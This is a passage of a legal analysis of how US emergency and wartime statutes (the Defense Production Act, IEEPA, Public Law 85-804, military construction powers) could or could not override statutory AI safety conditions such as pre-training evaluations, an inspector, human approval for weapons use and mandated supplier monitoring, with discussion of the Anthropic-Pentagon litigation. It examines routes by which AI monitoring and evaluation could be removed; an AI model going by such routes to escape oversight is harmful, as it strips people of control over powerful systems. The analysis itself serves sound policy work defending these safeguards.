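Condition 1 would restrict retraining more than it would restrict a change of contract. A federal body that orders a company to retrain a model is directing it to train a frontier system, which the example statute covers. The company could not start retraining until the existing system had passed its evaluations, and the project could not deploy the retrained model until that model had passed too.

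A contract change would not alter the model, so the earlier evaluation would remain valid unless Congress had tied it to particular uses. If it had not, a model that had passed as an assistant for intelligence analysts could be used in a targeting system without a new test. Condition 3 would still require a named human's approval before the model controlled weapons, but that person might have no evaluation of the new use.

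The protection in condition 4 depends on which safeguards Congress specifies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training that shapes the model's behaviour, software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. Rozenshtein's analysis covers the training and the policy. Monitoring software falls between those two, because a company can switch it off without retraining the model but must change the service it delivers.

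The government version of Claude had only limited monitoring. The monitoring recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see, and it could not intervene in what the model did. That history would make it hard for Anthropic to refuse a rated order on the ground that it never sells a model without full monitoring.

If condition 4 had required Anthropic's two restrictions by statute, Anthropic could have signed the Pentagon's clause permitting all lawful uses and kept both, because the clause does not permit a use that a statute forbids. The president's lawyers would then have had to argue that the DPA displaced condition 4, which is harder than arguing about terms of sale. Rozenshtein makes a broader version of this point, tracing the whole dispute to Congress's failure to set substantive rules for military AI.

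### Two courts on the supply-chain designations

On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. It challenged his use of 10 U.S.C. 3252, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems, in a federal trial court in San Francisco. It challenged his use of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, the only court that can hear challenges under that act. Both statutes are procurement laws that do not depend on a declared emergency, but the cases show how judges respond when officials cite national security against a supplier that insists on safeguards.

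Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. She found that the government had likely retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, and she wrote that the ban appeared "designed to punish" the company (Tillman, 2026, *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI*). The injunction did not protect Anthropic from the DPA. In a passage quoted by the radio station WFMD, Lin left the government free to take any lawful action available to it on 27 February, which would include a DPA order if such an order was lawful.

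The D.C. Circuit was less receptive, refusing on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, although it agreed to expedite it. Anthropic had presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control over how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of civil rights cases.

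An order of this kind decides only what happens while the case continues, but that period can matter more to a safety condition than the final ruling. If someone asked a court to stop training after a failed evaluation, the government would probably rely on the same reasoning. The harm on the other side would be a danger to the public, which judges may weigh more heavily than lost revenue but might also find more speculative.

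Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She decided the case without a trial, by summary judgment, and ruled for Anthropic on free speech, due process and the statute governing agency decisions. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum that an official wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government had also backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once the Pentagon was running it, and now relied on a loss of trust. Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not fit that definition.

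She also treated the DPA threat as evidence against the government. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to provide its services because they were essential to national security, which made it hard to believe that he feared sabotage. A government that wants to keep the option of using the DPA against a supplier may therefore weaken its case by also calling the supplier a security risk.

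Lin rejected one of Anthropic's main claims, that the president had exceeded his powers and violated the separation of powers. The steel companies won *Youngstown* with a similar argument. Anthropic's victory rested instead on the government's motives, its procedures and the limits of section 3252. Lin's rejection of that claim is a weak guide to what would happen if a president ordered a breach of condition 4, because no comparable statute protected Anthropic's restrictions.

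On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. That act is broader than section 3252 because it covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, even without a bad motive. The test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The majority also said it owed the Pentagon more deference on national security, and rejected the free speech and due process claims.

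Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. Her reading fits the word "manipulate" better, because the verbs around it describe sabotage, malicious changes and data extraction.

Both rulings remained in force in late November. The Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' defence work, but Lin's judgment still blocked the government-wide ban and the order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. The government's appeal against the March injunction was still open in October, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

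On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request and stressed that the ruling applies nationwide, because no other court of appeals can hear such cases (Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

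If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon could try to exclude a supplier for insisting on a safeguard that condition 4 requires, since the supplier's reasons would be irrelevant. The supplier would have a good answer, because Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion described a fear that Anthropic would block functions the Pentagon considered "contractually authorized and necessary", and a contract cannot authorise what a statute forbids.

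The threat of exclusion would also be weaker under the example statute. In February Hegseth could tell Anthropic that he had many other vendors. Condition 4 would bind those vendors too, so none could lawfully offer a model without the specified safeguards. The project might respond by building its own model, because condition 4 covers only private suppliers, but conditions 1 to 3 would still apply.

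### The Nvidia discussions

The DPA came up again in November 2026, after Jensen Huang lost his job as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, considered using the act to press the company's board to reinstate him, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*, which relays a Washington Post report of 26 November. A Pentagon official denied that either man had proposed this. Huang returned to his post after Trump and Vice President JD Vance became personally involved.

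The DPA gives the president no power to choose a company's executives. However, an administration official told the Washington Post that the government could use the act to make Nvidia shift production to less profitable military projects. Each order might be lawful on its own, because the Title I test is so easy to meet, and Nvidia would find it hard to prove that the real purpose was to influence the board. Baker had already observed, in a passage that Rozenshtein quotes, that "the availability of potential authority" can provide enough leverage even if no one invokes the law.

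The same tactic could work against an AI supplier. Officials could threaten rated orders that would tie up its computing capacity for months, and offer not to issue them if it stopped monitoring the project's use of its model. Condition 4 would still forbid the company to agree, but a court would have no order to review. If the company agreed anyway, it could not rely on the immunity in section 707 without an order, and it would be liable for fines and damages if someone outside the project found out.

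## What a declaration of national emergency unlocks

A president can use Title I of the DPA without declaring an emergency, but more than a hundred other statutory powers become available only after a declaration made under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 (NEA). The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* traces the act to 1973, when President Nixon threatened to fund military operations in Cambodia under a Civil War-era law if Congress refused him the money. A Senate committee then searched the federal code and found more than 470 emergency powers Congress had given the president.

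### How a president declares an emergency

The president declares a national emergency by issuing a proclamation, often as part of an executive order. Under the U.S. Code's *National Emergencies*, the president must send it to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, but Congress does not have to approve it.

Even after a declaration, officials may not exercise any emergency power "unless and until the President specifies the provisions of law" under which they will act, according to the U.S. Code. The president can name the statutes in the declaration itself or in a later order, and so can add powers over time to an emergency declared for one purpose. In March 2025, for example, President Trump used an order on mineral production to expand the energy emergency he had declared that January. *The Constitution and Emergencies* (Canaparo and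 Larkin, 2023), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, gives the older example of President Obama using the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to get round spending restrictions on a naval base in Bahrain.

An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless, in the 90 days before that date, the president publishes a renewal notice and sends it to Congress. Presidents routinely renew most emergencies. The oldest, which President Carter declared in November 1979 during the Iran hostage crisis, is still in effect more than four decades after the crisis ended. Congress can vote to end an emergency early, but the president can veto the resolution.

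The NEA does not define an emergency. Some statutes that depend on a declaration add their own test, such as IEEPA's requirement of an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, but most add very little. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, counts nearly 100 provisions for which the declaration is the only real precondition.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Its notes suggest that about 50 were still in force, compared with the 41 that Canaparo and Larkin counted in June 2023. Totals for the powers vary with the counting method. Goitein (2025) counts 137 provisions that a presidential declaration unlocks in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*. Michigan Public (2025) reports a Brennan Center total of 150, which probably includes 13 powers that require a declaration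 by Congress.

### What a declaration leaves in place

A declaration of national emergency activates powers that Congress wrote into other statutes, each with its own scope. It does not suspend any law by itself. If the president declared an AI emergency after the project's newest system failed its evaluation, all four conditions in the example statute would still apply, because the statute contains nothing about emergencies. To remove a condition, the president's lawyers would have to find a power elsewhere that covers it.

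Congress has occasionally granted emergency powers that would be broad enough to override safety conditions if they covered AI. The HEROES Act of 2003 lets the education secretary "waive or modify" the laws on federal student loans during a national emergency, and President Biden relied on it when he tried to cancel several hundred billion dollars of debt. The Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that even this wording did not authorize the cancellation. No equivalent law exists for AI. The three powers below are narrower, but each could affect a state AI project.

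### Public Law 85-804 and contract terms

Public Law 85-804, a 1958 act, is the main threat to safeguards that depend on a contract. It lets the president authorise agencies with defence functions to make and amend contracts without regard to other laws "relating to the making, performance, amendment, or modification of contracts". The president need only consider that this would help national defence. The power lasts during a national emergency and for six months afterwards.

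In practice, the power under Public Law 85-804 is always available. The National Emergencies Act exempts the law from its procedures, so the president does not have to name the law in a declaration or link its use to a particular emergency. Any of the roughly 50 current emergencies is enough. The exemption arguably also keeps the emergency that President Truman declared in December 1950 in effect for this purpose.

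President Eisenhower delegated the power in Executive Order 10789 of November 1958. The order covers the Defense Department and other agencies, including the Commerce Department, NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission, whose weapons work later passed to the Energy Department. Later presidents have extended it to more agencies. George W. Bush added the health department in October 2001, during the anthrax attacks. A state AI project run by Defense or Energy could therefore use the power without a new order from the White House.

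Agencies have mostly used the act to help contractors. They can raise a contract's price to rescue a company whose work is essential to defence, or correct a mistake in a contract. In 1978 the Navy used it to settle large claims by shipbuilders over cost overruns.

The act and the rules under it contain several limits:

- An agency may not use the act to pay a contractor its costs plus a percentage of those costs, or to avoid competitive bidding where a law requires it.
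- A senior official must approve any commitment above a modest sum. For very large ones, the agency must notify the armed services committees and wait for 60 days of continuous session.
- The contract must cite the act, explain the circumstances and record a finding that the change will help national defence.
- Agencies may not rely on the act if they have other adequate legal authority.

Most of these limits protect public money. An amendment that only deleted a monitoring requirement would commit no money, so neither the senior official's approval nor the 60-day wait would apply. The act also does not let an agency impose an amendment on a supplier, which is a more useful limit for safety. The act would therefore not have helped the Pentagon in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to change its terms. If a supplier refused, the government would have to combine the act with the DPA or find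 another supplier that agreed.

If a supplier agrees and the safeguards exist only as contract terms, Public Law 85-804 merely removes procurement rules that might get in the way, such as the rule that the government should get something in return for giving up a contractual right.

The act matters more if Congress has required the safeguards, and then the wording of condition 4 becomes important. If Congress required every contract with an AI supplier to contain a monitoring clause, that would be a law about the making of contracts, and the government could plausibly use the act to set it aside. The procurement rules support this reading. They forbid officials to use the act to omit certain clauses that other laws require, including clauses on overtime and construction wages. The drafters would probably not have needed such a list if the act could never displace a clause required by statute.

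The example statute instead puts the duty directly on the supplier. The government could argue that this is still a law relating to the "performance" of contracts, since the supplier has to obey it while performing one. But the same is true of pollution law and most of the criminal code, and Congress is very unlikely to have meant to let procurement officials waive those. Condition 4 should therefore survive in this form, as should conditions 1 to 3, which regulate the project's conduct rather than the contents of its contracts. If a training contract repeated the evaluation rule in condition 1, the agency could delete the clause, but the statute would still forbid training that broke the rule.

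Public Law 85-804 could weaken condition 4 in another way. Since 1971, Executive Order 10789 has let agencies promise to cover a contractor's losses from "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks, even if Congress has not appropriated money for them. Section 707 of the DPA does not reimburse suppliers, but such a promise would, removing much of their financial reason to insist on safeguards. The standard clause excludes losses from wilful misconduct by the contractor's principal officials, so a supplier whose executives knowingly broke condition 4 might lose its cover unless the agency agreed to a more generous clause.

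### DPA money without the usual notice

A state AI project might use the loans and purchase commitments in Title III of the DPA to finance a chip factory, or a data centre that a company would run on the project's behalf.

In normal times the government has to justify loans and loan guarantees. It must determine, broadly, that the product is essential and that industry will not supply it in time without support. According to the Congressional Research Service, it must also notify the responsible committees in writing before the total exceeds $50 million. Section 303, which covers purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies, is stricter. The president must personally make the determination, the committees must receive notice of the shortfall the money will address, and spending above $50 million requires an act of Congress.

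A declared emergency allows the president to waive the section 303 requirements, even if the emergency does not concern the product in question. Trump's March 2025 order on minerals relied on the energy emergency to waive them. Diamond objects that this emergency was doubtful, since the administration was obstructing wind power while claiming that the country lacked electricity. He also points out that the waiver leaves a court with almost nothing to review, because it removes every standard a judge could use to assess the spending.

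None of this releases anyone from the example statute. A data centre built with Title III money could not train a system that had failed its evaluation, and a supplier that received a Title III loan would still have to keep its safeguards. But the waiver does weaken Congress's control over the size of the project. Members might hear about a $2 billion purchase commitment only after the government had signed it, too late to attach further conditions or refuse to approve it.

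Congress would still control the total, since the money has to come from appropriations, which have been growing. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, and the Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027 alone. H.R. 7688, the House bill to renew the DPA, would abolish the emergency waiver of notice for loans and guarantees. But it would also end the requirement for an act of Congress before large section 303 spending, both in emergencies and in normal times.

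### Military construction and the border wall

The military construction power, 10 U.S.C. 2808, applies when the president declares a national emergency that "requires use of the armed forces". The defence secretary may then carry out construction projects that Congress has not authorised, if they are necessary to support that use. The money comes from other military construction projects whose funds the department has not yet committed. The secretary may act "without regard to any other provision of law", which is far broader than the wording of Public Law 85-804.

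The best-known use began when Trump asked Congress for $5.7 billion to build barriers on the Mexican border. After a 35-day government shutdown, Congress gave him $1.375 billion. He declared a national emergency on 15 February 2019, the day he signed the funding into law. According to Goitein, he said "I didn't need to do this" and that he wanted to build the wall faster.

In September 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper approved 11 barrier projects under section 2808. To pay for them, he took $3.6 billion from 127 military construction projects, about half of them overseas. The administration also moved $2.5 billion under a law on drug smuggling that does not require a declared emergency.

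Two federal trial courts ruled against the section 2808 projects that December. Judge David Briones in El Paso held that the spending violated the appropriations law that set the budget for barriers. Judge Haywood Gilliam in California held that the projects did not meet the terms of section 2808. Construction went ahead because Gilliam put his own order on hold during the appeal and the Fifth Circuit suspended Briones's injunction within a month. The Fifth Circuit later ruled that the plaintiffs in Briones's case had no standing to sue.

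The Ninth Circuit agreed with Gilliam in October 2020, by two votes to one. It found that the barriers were not necessary to support the armed forces, because their main purpose was to help the Department of Homeland Security, a civilian agency. It also found that they were not military construction, which has to take place on a military installation. The Army had tried to meet that requirement by assigning much of the border land to Fort Bliss, a base in Texas.

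President Biden ended the emergency and paused construction on 20 January 2021. The Pentagon cancelled the projects in April and recovered more than $2 billion for its own buildings. In July the Supreme Court vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment because circumstances had changed, so that judgment does not bind later courts. Trump declared a new border emergency on the first day of his second term and invoked section 2808 again.

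In the California cases, the courts ruled on whether the wall fitted section 2808 and did not decide whether the border situation was an emergency. A data centre for a state AI project would fit one part of the section better than the wall did, because the Army could build it on an existing base. The requirement that the emergency need the armed forces would be harder to meet, because a rival's progress in AI might alarm the president without calling for any use of troops. A war would make it much easier to argue that the requirement was met.

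Cost is a more practical obstacle. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, Congress capped section 2808 spending at $500 million for each emergency and $100 million for projects inside the United States, except in a declared war. A large AI data centre costs billions, so under these caps the power could pay for only a small part of one.

Even with unlimited money, section 2808 would override little of the example statute. The phrase "without regard to any other provision of law" describes how the secretary may undertake construction. If the inspector used condition 2 to halt work on a building, the government could argue that section 2808 let the work continue. The phrase does not cover what the project does inside the finished building, so it would not excuse a breach of conditions 1, 3 or 4.

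### The bulk-power emergency of August 2026

One of the newest emergencies concerns the electricity that AI depends on. On 26 August 2026, Trump declared foreign-made equipment in the high-voltage grid an unusual and extraordinary threat. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) lists the growth of data centres and AI among the reasons an attack on the grid would now do more damage. Trump had declared a similar emergency in May 2020. Biden suspended that order for 90 days in 2021, and the Brennan Center found no sign that any president had formally renewed or ended the 2020 emergency.

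The new order bans buying or installing foreign-made grid equipment if the energy secretary makes two findings. The first is that the supplier is linked to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to another country the secretary considers hostile. The second is that the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk, such as sabotage. The order covers transformers, large batteries, backup generators and control software, among other things. The secretary may also require owners to isolate or remove equipment they installed before the order. Any rules needed to carry out the order are due by 24 December.

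The order names IEEPA as the source of these powers. It does not name section 2808 or the Title III waiver, so officials could not use either under this emergency unless Trump issued another order naming them. He would only need to sign and publish it.

The order could delay a state AI project's power supply, but it does not affect any of the four safety conditions. Its ban applies "notwithstanding any contract entered into", and any licence or permit granted, before the date of the order, except where a statute provides otherwise. The same wording in an order on AI suppliers would leave condition 4 in force, but it could override a safeguard that a company had secured only by contract, if the underlying emergency power covered the transaction.

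## The International Emergency Economic Powers Act and its limits

Presidents have invoked IEEPA in most of the national emergencies they have declared, mostly to impose sanctions. Congress passed the act in 1977 to give presidents in peacetime some of the economic powers that the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 gives them in war. The act concerns dealings with foreigners, so it gives a president much less power to override a domestic safety condition than its name suggests.

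### The trigger and the foreign interest

Under the U.S. Code, the president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy, and the threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. A rival country nearing an AI breakthrough would probably qualify. The president could not base the declaration on a failed evaluation in the project's own laboratory, but could cite the rival's progress without mentioning the evaluation.

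The president may use the Act's powers only against the declared threat, and a new threat needs a new declaration. The president must also consult Congress "in every possible instance" and report to it immediately, then every six months.

Section 1702 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential authorities*, lets the president investigate, block, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit various dealings in property, such as acquiring, using, transferring, importing and exporting it. U.S. Supreme Court Justice Elena Kagan, in a separate opinion in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), multiplied the nine verbs by the 11 kinds of dealing and counted 99 possible actions.

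All 99 of these powers apply only to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". The Treasury's sanctions rules define this broadly, covering contracts, services and indirect interests. A foreign company's contract to supply chips would count, and the government might argue that a foreign fund's stake in an American AI developer does too.

Blocking property freezes it but leaves its ownership unchanged. The president can confiscate property only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only from foreigners who took part in the hostilities or attack or helped those who did. President George W. Bush used this power in March 2003 to take Iraqi government funds held in the United States. A president could not use it to take a foreign-owned data centre just because the project needed more computing power.

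The penalties for violating IEEPA are much heavier than those for disobeying a Title I order under the DPA. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

### Why IEEPA does not suspend an evaluation rule

Suppose the president declares an emergency over the rival's progress and orders the project to keep training after the failed evaluation. The president's lawyers would probably start with the verbs "nullify" and "void", but those verbs apply to dealings in property, such as a sale of shares to a Chinese company. Condition 1 is a duty Congress placed on a federal body, and no foreigner has a property interest in it.

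The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To end the Iran hostage crisis, the United States had agreed to return Iranian assets and move American companies' claims against Iran from American courts to an international tribunal. The Court held that IEEPA let the president cancel court orders that tied up the assets, but did not authorise him to suspend the companies' claims. It upheld the suspension anyway, because Congress had long accepted that presidents settle claims against foreign states. A president who suspended a safety evaluation would have no comparable history of congressional acceptance to rely on.

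The lawyers would have a slightly better argument against a supplier. IEEPA lets the president "direct and compel" the "use" of property, so they might say that a foreign investor's stake in an AI company lets the president make the company provide its model without the safeguards in condition 4. This would stretch the act a long way, since the investor might have no connection to the threat. IEEPA also has no general clause that overrides other statutes, and the DPA is a more natural tool for compelling a supplier.

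IEEPA does offer the supplier immunity. Nobody is liable "in any court" for anything done or omitted in good faith in reliance on an IEEPA order. A supplier that asked for the order so that it could escape condition 4 might lose this immunity for lack of good faith, a requirement that section 707 of the DPA does not spell out.

### Where IEEPA could interfere with safety

The act is more dangerous to safety arrangements that depend on foreigners. In 2020 President Trump used it against investigators at the International Criminal Court, which was examining the conduct of American personnel in Afghanistan, and his administration sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda. President Biden ended those sanctions, but Trump issued a similar order in February 2025. That July, a federal judge in Maine cited free speech in blocking its enforcement against two Americans who wanted to keep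 working with the court.

A president could use the same method to stop American companies from dealing with a foreign evaluator, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. If condition 1 required a pass from that institute, the ban would leave the project with no way to pass, and further training would remain illegal. The ban would do more damage to the safety condition if the foreign tests were an optional addition to weaker domestic ones, or if officials could choose a replacement. IEEPA would not reach the inspector in condition 2, who is an American official, but it could cut off any foreign experts the inspector had hired.

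A ban on a foreign supplier could affect condition 4. Suppose an AI company meets the condition with monitoring software from abroad, and the president bans it as a security risk. The company would have to remove the software. The immunity would probably cover the removal, but not a decision to keep supplying the model unmonitored, because the order would not require that.

The president could also use IEEPA to obstruct an agreement with a rival state. If the United States and China agreed to limit training and check each other's compliance, American companies might have to install Chinese monitoring devices in their data centres or pay fees to a joint inspection body. The president could block both. IEEPA exempts transactions that are ordinarily part of travel, so the president could not use it to stop Chinese inspectors from buying flights and hotel rooms, but immigration law separately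 allows the president to refuse them entry.

The same powers can support safety and security rules. In January 2024 the Commerce Department relied on IEEPA when it proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and to report foreigners who used their computers to train large models that could assist cyberattacks. A 2026 House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would prompt officials to consider IEEPA sanctions on companies that extract capabilities from American models, according to The Edge Singapore. But IEEPA could neither create nor suspend condition 1, because that condition governs what an American government project does with its own system.

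### The carve-out for information

Section 1702(b) bars the president from using the act to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", travel, most humanitarian donations, personal communications that transfer nothing of value, and the import or export of "information or informational materials".

Congress added the protection for informational materials in 1988, after officials seized magazines and books from countries under embargo. In 1994 it extended the protection to any format or medium. The Trading with the Enemy Act contains the same protection.

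A president who wanted to stop American companies from sharing safety information abroad would struggle to use IEEPA against a published evaluation report. A confidential report written for one foreign government has less legal protection, because in *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011) the Third Circuit upheld a Treasury rule that protects mass-produced material but lets the government regulate material made to a particular buyer's specifications. An engineer who warned a foreign counterpart by phone, without payment, could instead rely on the exemption for personal communications.

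The carve-out does not protect acts that the espionage laws prohibit, which would exclude much of a classified project's information. It also does not protect exports controlled under two sections of an older export law. Congress repealed those sections in 2018 but left the reference to them in IEEPA, so it is unclear which controlled exports the carve-out now excludes. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) describes a bill that would have updated the reference and given the Commerce Department clear authority to require licences for exporting certain AI systems.

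A developer could argue that model weights are information "regardless of format", since they are numbers that can be sent in a file. If a court agreed, the carve-out that protects a safety warning could also stop the president from using IEEPA to block the export of a dangerous model.

### The TikTok rulings

On 6 August 2020 President Trump invoked IEEPA against TikTok, a video app owned by Beijing-based ByteDance, with more than 100 million American users. He said the Chinese government could use the app to collect Americans' data and spread propaganda. He relied on an emergency he had declared in 2019 over foreign communications technology. The Commerce Department then banned five kinds of transaction. App stores were to stop distributing and updating TikTok on 27 September, and from 12 November other companies were to stop providing the hosting and network services it needed.

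No part of the ban took effect. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the app-store ban on the day it was due to start. Three people who earned money from their TikTok videos also sued in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, and on 30 October Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked all five of the ban's prohibitions in their case, *Marland v. Trump* (2020). Nichols extended his order to all five on 7 December.

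The government said it was regulating business transactions and that any effect on videos was incidental. Both judges found that the prohibitions probably regulated informational materials indirectly, but they used different tests. Beetlestone looked at the effect, which was to stop Americans from exchanging videos with the rest of the world. She noted that before 1988 the government had defended restrictions on information as side effects of trade measures, and that Congress had added the word "indirectly" to end this.

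In his December opinion, Judge Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered the purpose of the restrictions on TikTok. The president's order and a Commerce memorandum had both named the flow of data and propaganda as targets. Nichols suggested that the government might be able to close a newspaper for smuggling drugs without indirectly regulating news, but that it could not close the paper to stop the news. He also faulted Commerce for ignoring an obvious alternative, a sale of TikTok's American business that another part of the government was already negotiating.

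The choice of test could decide a dispute over AI safety information. Suppose the president bans payments to foreign evaluators to prevent the theft of model weights, as he describes it, and the ban stops the publication of their safety reports in the United States. The ban might well violate the carve-out under Beetlestone's test. Under Nichols's test, the result would depend on the reasons officials had recorded, and a careful administration would record only the aim of preventing theft.

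The government warned both courts that their reading would create an "IEEPA-free zone" that hostile states could exploit. Nichols thought this argument had some merit but found no support for it in the text. Beetlestone replied that Congress had created the zone itself and had already weighed national security against the free exchange of information. She also rejected the claim that courts could not review the ban, holding that judges might have to leave the declaration of an emergency to the president but could still decide whether the actions that followed were within the statute.

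These rulings are good evidence that an exception inside an emergency power can hold up in court. The president had declared an emergency and had a plausible foreign threat, and he still lost before the ban began. However, both judges granted only preliminary injunctions, and President Biden revoked the order in June 2021 before any appeals court had ruled on the carve-out. Congress later passed a separate law to force a sale of TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025. The carve-out had left that decision to Congress, and a similar exception for AI evaluations could also leave the decision to Congress.

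### The tariff ruling of February 2026

In *Learning Resources*, decided on 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA's power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to tax it. Small businesses and 12 states had sued after President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits in 2025 and used the act to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods was 145%.

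Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the main opinion, but a majority joined only parts of it. Six justices agreed that "regulate" does not ordinarily mean "tax", that when Congress grants tariff powers it does so clearly and with limits, and that none of the other verbs in IEEPA concerns raising revenue. They also thought it significant that no earlier president had found a tariff power in the act.

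Only Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. They rejected the government's argument that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes. Kagan and two others considered the doctrine unnecessary because ordinary interpretation led to the same result.

The majority's method would weaken a president's claim that a broadly worded emergency law implicitly permits suspending a safety statute. When Congress lets officials set other laws aside, it usually says so, as it did in the HEROES Act and the military construction power, but IEEPA contains no such wording.

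The major questions doctrine is a less certain defence for a safety condition. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the student debt case, a majority refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh's dissent in *Learning Resources*, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued for an exception in foreign affairs. A president would surely describe a race with a rival's AI programme as a matter of foreign affairs and defence. If those three justices accepted that description, upholding the safety condition would require the votes of justices who prefer not to use the doctrine at all.

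The ruling may also be less useful against the DPA than it first appears. The majority distinguished IEEPA from section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* explains that the Court held in 1976 that section 232 authorises licence fees. The majority treated IEEPA differently partly because section 232 lets the president take whatever action he "deems necessary". The DPA's allocation power contains similar language, so government lawyers could rely on the distinction. They would still have to show that a power to distribute scarce goods includes a power to remove a safeguard required by statute.

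The Court did not define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports, and Kagan wrote that quotas and quarantines would fit that power well. The Court also did not decide whether judges may review the declaration of an emergency. The decision left intact the powers to block property and prohibit transactions, so a president can still use IEEPA to cut off a foreign evaluator or supplier if the order avoids the exceptions.

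## Wartime statutes and the president's claim to constitutional authority

A president can use the DPA, the NEA and IEEPA in peacetime. War adds powers that depend on how the war began. War also makes presidents more likely to claim that the Constitution lets them disregard a statute.

### Declared war, authorised force and neither

Congress has declared war 11 times, most recently in June 1942 against Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. Since then it has instead authorised presidents to use force, for example in 2001 against those behind the attacks of 11 September and in 2002 against Iraq. Presidents have also begun hostilities without either a declaration or an authorisation.

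A declaration of war has by far the widest effect at home. The Congressional Research Service's *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force*, last updated in 2014, lists more than 250 standby powers that can be triggered by a declaration of war, a state of war or a declared national emergency. Once Congress declares war, the president can ban trade with the enemy, detain or deport its nationals, order factories to make arms, and take over transport and communications systems.

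An authorisation to use force does not by itself activate any of these powers, but it lifts the 60-day limit that the War Powers Resolution of 1973 places on hostilities Congress has not approved. Presidents have also argued that an authorisation creates unwritten exceptions to other statutes.

Many statutes apply in "war" or a "time of war" without specifying a declared war. The executive decides first whether an undeclared conflict qualifies, and courts have sometimes disagreed. For example, courts held that a law allowing the court-martial of civilians who accompany the armed forces applied only in declared wars. Congress extended it to other military operations in 2006. The Trading with the Enemy Act applies in any state of war, declared or not. It lets the government take ownership of foreign property, which IEEPA allows only in narrow circumstances, so a state AI project could use it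 to acquire a foreign-owned data centre. As with IEEPA, nothing in the Act would excuse the project from an evaluation.

In late 2026 the United States was fighting a war that Congress had neither declared nor authorised. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February, and the War Powers Resolution required President Trump to stop within 60 days unless Congress approved. According to Executive Functions' *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy*, he and senior officials had called the resolution unconstitutional, but his letter to Congress on 1 May did not rely on that claim. He wrote that hostilities had "terminated", citing a ceasefire. In July he told Congress that military action had restarted (CBS News, *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers*, 2026). The war was still under way on 24 November, when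 Anderson (2026) judged in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that even the Democrats' comfortable majorities in the next Congress would fall well short of the votes needed to override a veto.

The war with Iran does not activate any law that requires Congress to have declared war. But a president's lawyers could plausibly argue that it satisfies a statute that requires only a "time of war", even if the project's rival had nothing to do with Iran. The D.C. Circuit has already given weight to an "active military conflict" in Anthropic's case, without asking whether Congress had approved it.

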